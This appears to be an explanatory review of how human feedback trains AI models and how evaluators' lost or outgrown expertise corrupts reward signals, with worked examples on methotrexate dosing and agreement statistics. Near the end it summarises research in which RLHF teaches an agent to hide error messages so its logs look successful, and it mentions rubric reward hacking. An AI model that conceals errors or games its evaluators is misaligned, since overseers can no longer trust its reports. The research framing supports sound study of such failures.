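# Reliability of human feedback for training AI when evaluators lose domain expertise

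## How human judgements train AI systems and where expertise matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After initial training on large amounts of internet text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. RLHF is one of the later steps that make it answer questions in a way people find useful. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an output is used to train or test the system, whether a paid annotator, a specialist or an ordinary user. Evaluators can only reward qualities they can recognise. Nearly anyone can judge a birthday poem, but some outputs require domain expertise, the knowledge and practised skill needed to tell a correct output from a plausible wrong one in a given subject.

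### From a comparison to a trained model

In a hypothetical case, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks a chatbot how to take their prescribed methotrexate tablets, and the model drafts two answers. Answer A is warm, well organised and easy to read, and gives the dose as once a day. Answer B is curt and a little clumsy, and gives it as once a week. B is right, because arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. A pharmacist would spot the error at once, but most other people would notice only that A is nicer to read.

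The standard recipe for training AI on human feedback goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). An evaluator first compares two answers, A and B, and picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce this rating to a winner and a loser before they use it, so the evaluator's reasons are lost. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

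Developers then use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts evaluators' judgements by giving every answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores and exp is the exponential function. The chance that an evaluator prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers adjust the reward model so that its scores make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that comparisons reveal only differences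 between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these chances, so no point on the scale means "correct".

Suppose 70 of 100 evaluators prefer answer A, which is friendly but gives the wrong dose, to answer B. The best-fitting score for A is then higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. If 95 of 100 pharmacists picked B instead, B would lead by about 2.94. A reward model is rarely trained on a hundred votes for one pair. It learns whatever features winning answers share across thousands of pairs, and warmth and tidy layout recur far more often than the dosing schedule of methotrexate.

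In the last stage, optimisation, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Without the penalty, a model optimised for an imperfect score will exploit the score's weaknesses. The size of τ matters a good deal. If the model could give only A or B and started out giving them equally often, the best solution with τ at 1 would be to give A 70% of the time, which matches the vote. With τ at 0.25, it would be to give A about 97% of the time, turning the evaluators' lopsided vote into a nearly fixed habit.

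Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The evaluator's choice matters just as much in these methods.

### Who evaluates, and what still depends on them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes workers whom the company engages through data work platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Companies also hire specialists. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a network of more than 260 physicians across 26 specialties, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Users also give feedback when they click a thumb up or down or choose between two answers. OpenAI says the training data for GPT-5.6 includes information from users, human trainers and researchers. Depending on the product, a company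 may train on the clicks or use them only for measurement.

Users are poorly placed to judge whether an answer is factually correct, because someone who asks a question such as how to take methotrexate usually does not know the answer.

Human comparisons make up a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct answers directly. Elsewhere they can use another AI model as the judge. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI preference at less than a cent. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies mix the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) briefly describes reinforcement learning that helps models follow written guidelines and policies, but does not mention human raters. Lambert reports that companies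 still see human preference data as a serious competitive advantage, and that people remain essential for establishing correct answers and for work at the limit of what models can do. In some of the research Lambert reviews, sending the hard items to humans and the rest to an AI judge gave the best results. If this becomes standard practice, evaluators will make fewer judgements, but those judgements will depend more on expertise.

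Much of that expertise now enters through rubrics, which are written scoring criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which each prompt has its own list of criteria, each with a positive or negative weight. An AI verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted marks add up to the reward. Suppose a rubric for the methotrexate question gives five points for stating the weekly schedule, two for explaining side effects and two for friendly language. Answer A explains the side effects and is friendly, so it gets four points. Answer B states only the schedule and wins with five. If the rubric's writer did not think of the schedule, A wins by four points to zero every time the verifier applies that rubric.

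A rubric therefore moves the expertise from the person judging to the person writing the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this deliberately for document searches that only a subject specialist can judge. Specialists grade a small sample and explain their grades. The researchers distil the explanations into a rubric that an AI can apply, then test it against a separate set of specialist judgements before using it in training. Sometimes an AI writes the rubric too. Lambert reproduces a prompt that has a model write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question from a reference answer, which supplies the expertise. Each criterion must be clear enough for a non-expert to apply. Rubrics have also spread to questions with checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers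 work that uses them to penalise bad reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong check would miss.

AI verifiers also make mistakes, so somebody has to check them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared candidate verifiers with the majority vote of a reference panel on 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, counting the criteria that each verifier wrongly passed or failed. The panel's own accuracy limits how reliable these counts can be.

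### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Plenty of feedback needs no special knowledge. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that an annotator's judgement can play. In the role of extension, annotators answer as the system's designers would. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the role of evidence, annotators' judgements give the designers reason to believe something, even if they had thought otherwise. This may be a fact or what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In the role of authority, annotators settle a question because they represent the public, and the question need not have a right answer.

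A chatbot's maker can largely decide whether it should sound warm or brisk, so evaluators who judge tone are extending the maker's taste. The correct methotrexate schedule, however, is a matter of fact. Coyne treats judgements about whether a medication dosage is correct as evidence about a fact, and argues that for such questions developers should choose annotators for their domain expertise and may exclude others. Losing that expertise harms feedback on these questions, but it would hardly affect a poll on offensive jokes, where evaluators qualify by belonging to the community.

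The boundary is not always clear, for two reasons. First, Coyne allows that designers may want their annotators to track the truth, in which case even annotators in the role of extension need the relevant knowledge. The second and bigger problem is that annotators usually compare outputs by casting a single vote that covers every quality at once. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a polite note about checking recent sources. The evaluator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct for its time and also fuller and more courteous. Nobody can tell from the vote which of those qualities decided it. Coyne's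 remedy is to have different annotators judge different qualities, under rules that suit each one. A pharmacist would then judge the dose and someone else the tone, though this would cost more.

### Three ways to lack expertise

A pharmacist who once knew the weekly dosing rule by heart may stop noticing wrong schedules after ten years of letting dispensing software check every dose. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A trainee who has always worked with the software may never learn to spot such errors, which is a failure to acquire the skill. A pharmacist may also keep the skill but find it insufficient when the model's work becomes harder, for example when it shifts from routine prescriptions to a plan for combining six drugs in a patient with failing kidneys.

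Deskilling, failure to acquire a skill, and outgrown skill need to be measured differently, though people often group them together as declining expertise. Deskilling means that a person performs worse than they did before. Researchers can detect a failure to acquire a skill by comparing newcomers who trained with the AI tool to newcomers who trained without it. Both comparisons can miss an outgrown skill, because the evaluator's score on a fixed exam holds steady while they catch a smaller share of the errors in the newest models' output. Practice may restore a lost skill, but it will do little for a pharmacist who has kept all their knowledge and still doesn't know enough for the task. Whether skills fade when people rely on AI is a question for clinical and workplace studies.

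In medicine, models could plausibly outgrow the skill of the experts who evaluate them. OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with model answers, across 3,500 reviewed responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result shows only that the panel thought the model wrote better answers. The panel may still have been able to judge those answers, because judging is commonly easier than writing, a gap that Lambert treats as a core reason why preference data works at all. However, the test could not have exposed an error that the panel missed.

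### Random and systematic error

The effect of inexpert judgements on a model depends more on the pattern of mistakes than on their number. Random errors favour no particular kind of output, so they average out over many judgements. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, which favour the same kind of output across evaluators, as when many of them prefer confident wrong answers.

Suppose 101 evaluators vote on the methotrexate pair, and each independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose A's friendly prose sways them, so that each has a 60% chance of picking A, the wrong answer. Individual accuracy has fallen only from 60% to 40%, but the majority will now be wrong about 98% of the time. Hiring more evaluators of the same sort will make the wrong result more certain.

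Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased. Lambert also lists several biases that human evaluators pass on to models, including preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. The rule probably describes evaluators who know enough about the subject to form some judgement of their own. People who have lost that knowledge fall back on what they can still see, which is fluency, length and confidence. They all see much the same thing, so their choices are not random. Confidence is a poor guide. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it, though the company does not trace this to human feedback.

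### From declining expertise to a worse model

The worry about evaluators and expertise is a chain of four claims:

1. Evaluators' expertise declines relative to the work they judge, in one of the three ways above.
2. Their judgements get worse as a result, on questions that matter.
3. The model trained on those judgements learns the errors.
4. Checks on the evaluators or on the model either catch the errors or fail to.

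Any of these links can fail. A pharmacist may lose some skill and still know that methotrexate is taken weekly. Worse judgements may amount to random error, which will average out over enough comparisons. The trained model may keep giving the right dose because its earlier training on medical text outweighs a modest influence from the reward model. And a developer who checks the dose in a drug reference will find the mistake even if the evaluators missed it. Researchers have mostly tested these links one at a time, on different people and different models, so strong evidence for one link doesn't show that the next one holds.

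## Measures of evaluator reliability

A developer can check whether evaluators' judgements are getting worse by comparing each judgement with another evaluator's, with the same evaluator's earlier judgement of the same item, or with the correct answer. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* calls a match between evaluators "reliability" and a match with a gold standard "validity". Reliability is much easier to measure because nobody has to know the correct answer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports that annotation teams often use agreement as their main sign of quality. RLHF developers often don't publish even that. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no agreement statistics.

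### Agreement between evaluators

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same judgement. Chance inflates it. If two evaluators each approve 90% of answers at random, without reading any of them, they will still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each evaluator approved at random but at their own usual rate. For the two careless evaluators, both numbers are 0.82, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two evaluators, and weighted kappa counts ratings that are close as partial agreement.

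A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when one judgement is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data from two veterinary specialists who examined the eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was sound enough for breeding. On the left eyes the specialists agreed 88% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.18. They had passed nearly every eye, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the agreements split evenly between passes and fails, raw agreement stayed at 88% but kappa rose to 0.77. One remedy is to report agreement separately for each category. In the original data it was 94% for passes and 22% for fails, so the specialists seldom agreed on which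 eyes to fail.

Kappa can fall as a model improves, even if its evaluators remain equally skilled. Suppose two evaluators each catch 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flag 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of a model's answers are wrong, kappa is about 0.58. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, kappa is about 0.33. A developer who tracked only kappa could mistake this fall for a loss of expertise.

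Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement among evaluators with the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it works with any number of evaluators, missing judgements and several kinds of scale, which suits paid annotation, where few people judge every item. Its values are interpreted like kappa's, and a negative value points to systematic disagreement. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 among three psychiatrists on one scoring factor. For ordinary preference labelling, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25. The annotators' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing between two answers.

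When evaluators give numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from evaluators' biases and random error. It has two main versions, consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose the answers' scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, and one evaluator always scores exactly one point below the other. The consistency version is 1 because it ignores the constant gap, while the absolute agreement version is about 0.67 because it counts the gap as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both when they differ, because the difference reveals a bias. However, it reveals only a bias that the evaluators do not share. If both scored every confident answer two points too high, that would not lower either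 version.

These measures can give very different results for the same data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, below the usual standard for reliable data, while the intraclass correlation for the panel's average grade was 0.802, which counts as good. The panel's figure is higher because averaging reduces random error. By the standard formula, if three evaluators each have a reliability of 0.571, their average grade has a reliability of 0.80. For a rarely used label, kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.846. To interpret an agreement figure, readers therefore need to know the measure, the number of evaluators behind each score and how often each label occurs.

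### How evaluators can agree and be wrong

Suppose 100 answers include 30 wrong ones, and no evaluator flags a correct answer. Evaluators A and B catch the same 10 errors and miss the other 20. Evaluators C and D each catch 24 errors and miss 6, but C's six are different from D's.

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 100% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | about 0.67 |
| Errors each evaluator catches | 33% | 80% |
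| Accuracy of each evaluator | 80% | 94% |
| Errors that at least one of the two catches | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

C and D disagree on 12 answers, six that only C missed and six that only D missed. Each flags 24 answers and passes 76, so chance agreement is 0.24² + 0.76², or about 0.635, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635), or about 0.67. A and B score higher on any agreement measure, but they approve two thirds of the errors. A third person who investigated C and D's disagreements would find all 12 errors that only one of them had missed, but the errors that A and B miss produce no disagreements to investigate.

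If C and D spend ten years relying on the same software and end up with the abilities of A and B, kappa rises from 0.67 to 1 while the share of errors that each catches falls from 80% to 33%. If they instead forget different things, kappa falls, which gives some warning. Agreement is therefore least useful for detecting a decline that all the evaluators share, and a common tool or a common gap in training could well cause one.

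*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a judgement as the true answer plus three errors. The first comes from the item, which may be ambiguous or difficult for everybody. The second comes from lasting traits of the person, including expertise. In the paper's example, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The third is a temporary lapse, as when a tired annotator gets an easy question about Venus wrong on one day and right on another. Measuring agreement amounts to subtracting one evaluator's judgement from another's, which cancels out the true answer and every error the two share.

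Evaluators can also share misunderstandings about subjects that are not hard or technical. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of people who label pupils' engagement in class. If they all overlook pupils who are engaged but quiet, they will agree with each other, and an AI trained on their labels will overlook those pupils too.

### Consistency on repeated items

Researchers can also show an evaluator the same item twice and count how often the judgement stays the same, but they rarely do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 papers that reported such a check among more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing. In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, and repeated their original label 74.2% of the time. The rate was no higher than 80.5% on any of the four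 tasks, even though two were language tasks that researchers usually consider objective. The team had picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably give a higher figure.

Specialised work has produced similar numbers. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave repeated questions exactly the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Each annotator saw only five repeated questions, so one changed answer would move that person's agreement rate by 20 percentage points. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most earlier checks repeated items within one session, when people can remember their earlier answers, and two studies that varied the interval between ratings found that consistency fell as it grew.

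Consistency on repeated items is a good test for guessing, because someone who guesses between two options will match their own earlier answer only about half the time. It does not detect mistakes that an evaluator makes every time. Evaluator A could judge all 100 answers again, miss the same 20 errors and still get a perfect consistency score.

### Error detection and false alarms

To find those 20 errors, the developer needs the correct answers. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is a poor measure because an evaluator who approved all 100 answers without reading them would be 70% accurate. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether AI models confirm false claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy for the same reason. A model that always says "no" answers correctly on every false claim, and the overall score depends on how many false claims the testers chose to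 include.

The error detection rate avoids this by counting only flawed outputs and measuring the share that the evaluator marked as flawed. It can also mislead, because an evaluator who flags everything detects 100% of errors, so it needs to appear next to the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the evaluator marks as flawed. The false positive rate, as this subject uses the term, is instead the share of incorrect outputs that the evaluator approves. If evaluators must either flag or approve each output, it equals 100% minus the detection rate and adds no information.

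Detection and false-alarm rates together can separate a loss of skill from a change in strictness. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, assumes that an evaluator has some sense of how suspicious each answer looks and flags any answer above a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, is the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate after converting each to units on a bell curve. Suppose a pharmacist used to flag 80% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones, and now flags 50% and 14%. Sensitivity is about 1.1 both before and after the change, which suggests that the pharmacist catches far fewer errors because of a higher threshold rather than deskilling. Either problem harms the model's training, but clearer instructions might restore the old threshold, while they could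 not restore lost knowledge.

Researchers have used this method to test whether training works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a training session improved analysts' sensitivity in telling AI-generated images from real ones by 0.36. Their threshold for calling an image fake shifted slightly, but that could have been chance. The analysts had therefore become better at telling the images apart, and had not simply started to call more of them fake.

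Measuring evaluators' accuracy assumes that the answer key is right. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a fairly thorough set of checks: items with obvious planted faults to catch inattention, 210 items that a more expert team had also scored, and agreement among the three ordinary annotators, who all gave the same score 81% of the time. Here, the accuracy score measures how closely annotators match the expert team. If the experts came to share a misconception with the annotators, the score would stay high. An answer key from a drug reference or a laboratory result avoids this problem.

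### Difficulty and change over time

Most answers from a good model are easy to judge, so a decline in an evaluator's accuracy on the hard ones barely changes the average. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are easy and 50 are hard. If an evaluator's accuracy stays at 98% on the easy answers but drops from 80% to 40% on the hard ones, overall accuracy falls only from 97.1% to 95.1%. Someone reading the overall figure would probably dismiss the drop as a temporary fluctuation, although the evaluator now misjudges most of the hard answers, which are the ones developers hire experts to judge.

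Studies should therefore report results separately for easy and hard items. *MathDebugger* (2025) reports agreement this way. Two trained annotators judged whether mathematical questions and answers were correct, and their kappa was at least 0.87 on simple items and at least 0.72 on challenging ones. Studies should also define difficulty independently of the evaluators being tested. If "hard" means the items they disagree on, the 20 errors that A and B both miss will count as easy.

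When evaluators compare two answers, it would also help to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct answer looks better and pairs in which the wrong one does. An evaluator who always picks the better-looking answer will be right on every pair of the first kind and wrong on every pair of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, that evaluator's average accuracy is 50%, the same as for someone who flips a coin. Only the separate scores can distinguish this systematic error from the coin-flipper's random errors.

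Splitting the results leaves fewer items in each group. An evaluator who judges 100 items a month from the mix above will see about five hard ones, and a drop from four correct to two could easily be chance. Even with 50 hard items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends publishing confidence intervals with agreement figures, and they are at least as important for scores on small groups of items. Developers can pool hard items over several months or include more of them in a test than occur in ordinary work.

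To detect a decline in evaluators' reliability, a developer has to repeat a test with the same people and comparable items. A fixed test can miss that evaluators' skills are no longer enough to judge newer models, so the developer also needs items from the newest models. If evaluators score lower on those, the developer needs to compare their judgments with those of stronger evaluators or with outside evidence, because the items have changed too.

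### Inconsistency in two feedback datasets

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings in feedback data do not express a real opinion. It examines PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

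In one of several diagnostics, the researchers searched PRISM for people who had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which are opinions that people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for their large gaps, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but provide little evidence of how common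 it is.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. On three such pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

The 18.6% figure is based on another measure, the inconsistency ratio. The researchers sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other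 half, so inconsistency was not just random error. However, prompts on one theme can differ a good deal in severity, and an annotator who notices this will give them different scores, so some of what the ratio counts as inconsistency could be good judgement.

A simulation in the study's appendix makes the headline result look less dramatic. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, comparing draws from all annotators with draws from only the more consistent or less consistent half. The verdict changed on 17 prompts with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half. A comparison with dropping a random half would show how much of this is chance. A changed verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right. The study gives good reason to think that the choice of annotators can decide the label when panels are small, but it leaves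 open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

The study gives little support for treating inconsistency as incompetence. Inconsistency varied smoothly across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, and their demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it. Experts can be inconsistent as well. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert label the parts of three Sumerian myths several times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's own attempts was only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the labelling scheme cannot explain this, because the expert had invented it, but the result comes from one person on a task with no correct answers.

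The two explanations are harder to tell apart on factual questions, because someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may also have no settled opinion. One PRISM annotator scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find, at 89 and later at 15. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, but the same inconsistency would be expected from someone who does not know the rules of geocaching. They suggest that annotators without technical expertise may produce non-attitudes when they judge content about reactors or hacking.

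Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate the causes of disagreement by measuring whether evaluators agree with themselves as well as with each other. Evaluators who agree with themselves but not with each other would probably hold different views, while evaluators who do neither would be facing an ambiguous or difficult item, or working badly. Two specialists classified the items by hand, but the results did not fit this scheme, and the specialists often disagreed with each other.

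When an item has a correct answer, repeating it helps distinguish knowledge from guessing and false belief. An evaluator who knows that methotrexate is taken weekly will judge the dose correctly both times. One who is guessing will often be right once and wrong once, and one who firmly believes the drug is taken daily will be wrong both times. A filter that removes inconsistent evaluators would therefore drop the one who guesses and keep the one with the false belief.

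## Theoretical models of evaluator error and declining expertise

Evaluators who guess damage a reward model differently from those who hold a firm false belief, and simple arithmetic can roughly estimate the damage from each. Economists have also modelled how a society might run short of people who know enough to judge. Nearly all of this work uses assumed numbers, so it is most useful for identifying what researchers would need to measure.

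### Random error

Suppose that evaluators who never slipped would prefer the better of two answers 70% of the time. Now let a share e of their labels flip at random. A true preference p then appears in the data as

(1 − 2e)p + e

As an illustration, with an error rate e of 0.1, the 70% appears as 66%, and with e at 0.3 it appears as 58%. The better answer stays ahead as long as e is below 0.5, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16 and then to 8.

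A smaller lead takes more labels to distinguish from chance, and halving the lead quadruples the number needed. If evaluators flip a fraction e of their labels, the number therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². For the lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold, the developer needs about 25 labels with no flips, 39 when e is 0.1, and 156 when e is 0.3, four times as many as at 0.1. When e is 0.45, evaluators are close to guessing at random and the developer needs about 2,500 labels.

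Extra labels make the developer surer which answer leads, but they do not restore the size of the lead. The best-fitting gap between the two reward scores falls from 0.85 to 0.66 and then to 0.32. If the language model starts out giving both answers equally often and τ is 0.25, it will end up giving the better one 97%, 93% or 78% of the time, respectively. A developer who knew e could correct for this by solving the formula for p. Random error therefore mostly increases the number of labels needed, provided that it affects every kind of question equally.

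### Systematic error

Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer do more harm. Suppose every comparison sets a sound but plain answer against a polished but flawed one. Evaluators who see the flaw choose the sound answer, and those who miss it choose the polished one 80% of the time. If 60% of evaluators see the flaw, the sound answer gets all of their votes and 20% of the rest, or 68% in total. If only 30% see it, the sound answer gets 44%. These percentages are illustrative too. The last column of the table again assumes that the model initially gives both answers equally often and that τ is 0.25.

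| Evaluators who see the flaw | Comparisons that the sound answer wins | How often the trained model gives the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | over 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 44% | 28% |
| 0% | 20% | under 1% |

The reward reverses when fewer than 37.5% of evaluators see the flaw, and below that threshold more labels only strengthen the wrong conclusion. The threshold depends on how often evaluators who miss the flaw choose the polished answer. If they choose at random, the reward never reverses, however few evaluators see the flaw. If they choose the polished answer 60% of the time, the threshold is about 17%, and if they always choose it, the threshold is 50%. Developers could therefore protect the reward by finding evaluators who see more flaws, or by showing them pairs of answers that look equally good.

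Just as average accuracy can hide a decline on hard items, an average detection rate can hide cases where the reward model learns to prefer the flawed answer. Evaluators who detect 90% of simple errors and 30% of subtle ones may look safe overall, but the reward model can still learn the wrong preference where the errors are subtle. The calculation is also somewhat optimistic about evaluators, since it assumes that they penalize every flaw they notice and never see a flaw in a sound answer. Training experiments are needed to test whether real models follow this arithmetic.

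### Evaluators who are reliable on some subjects only

Researchers usually describe an individual evaluator's random error with a reliability parameter, β, which they add to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the true values of the two answers. An evaluator with β = 0 chooses at random. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary formula, and an evaluator with β = 3 chooses an answer that is better by one point 95% of the time. These errors are most common when the answers are close in value. An evaluator with β = 1 gets 27% of pairs wrong when the answers are one point apart, but only 5% when they are three points apart.

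A single β per evaluator is not enough, because reliability also varies with the subject. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on both the evaluator and the pair being compared. They define the "expertise problem" as choosing which evaluator to ask about which pair when the developer cannot observe anyone's β.

They tested the idea with four simulated evaluators, each most reliable at the centre of its speciality and less reliable further from it. An algorithm used the evaluators' comparisons to learn two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. When the algorithm chose evaluators at random, its average final score over five runs was 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When it always chose the most reliable evaluator for the pair being compared, the averages were 756 and 890. The walking result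 is more convincing because the pole scores varied so much between runs.

Some pairs fell outside every evaluator's speciality. Choosing pairs of similar behaviour to avoid this raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because similar pairs gave the algorithm less information. The algorithm also had access to the true β values, which, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge, no developer has for real people.

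Uneven reliability can turn random error into systematic error. Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model as a regression that gives each feature of an answer a weight. Suppose a correct dose is truly worth two points and a friendly tone one point. Evaluators judge tone with reliability β = 1, but they know little pharmacology, so they judge doses with β = 0.25. If a reward model is trained on pairs that differ only in tone or only in dose, under the assumption that all the judgements are equally reliable, it will give tone one point and the correct dose half a point. It will then score a friendly answer with the wrong dose above a curt answer with the right one, although no evaluator favoured wrong doses.

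Shared false beliefs also make it difficult to estimate β from evaluators' choices. An evaluator with a positive β is always more likely to choose the better answer, so the parameter cannot represent such a belief. If nine evaluators mistakenly believe that patients take methotrexate daily and one pharmacist disagrees, an algorithm that infers reliability from agreement will rate the pharmacist lowest.

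### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Evaluators may also judge badly because they cannot see everything an AI did, for example when an agent runs many commands and the user sees only a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the evaluator compares observations, such as log files, forms a belief about what probably happened in each case, and tends to prefer the observation that suggests the better outcome on average. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns only how good the work looks to the evaluator, and it trains the AI to maximise that.

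The main theorem of Lang and colleagues applies when the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. A fully trained AI must then show at least one of two faults compared with the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the AI earns more approval while the evaluator overestimates its work by more. In overjustification, the AI gives up some real value and the evaluator underestimates its work by less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan what to do next.

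In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no message about the second installation, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one with an error message, and RLHF will teach the agent to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing messages, RLHF will teach the agent to print a long, unwanted log to prove that it did the job.

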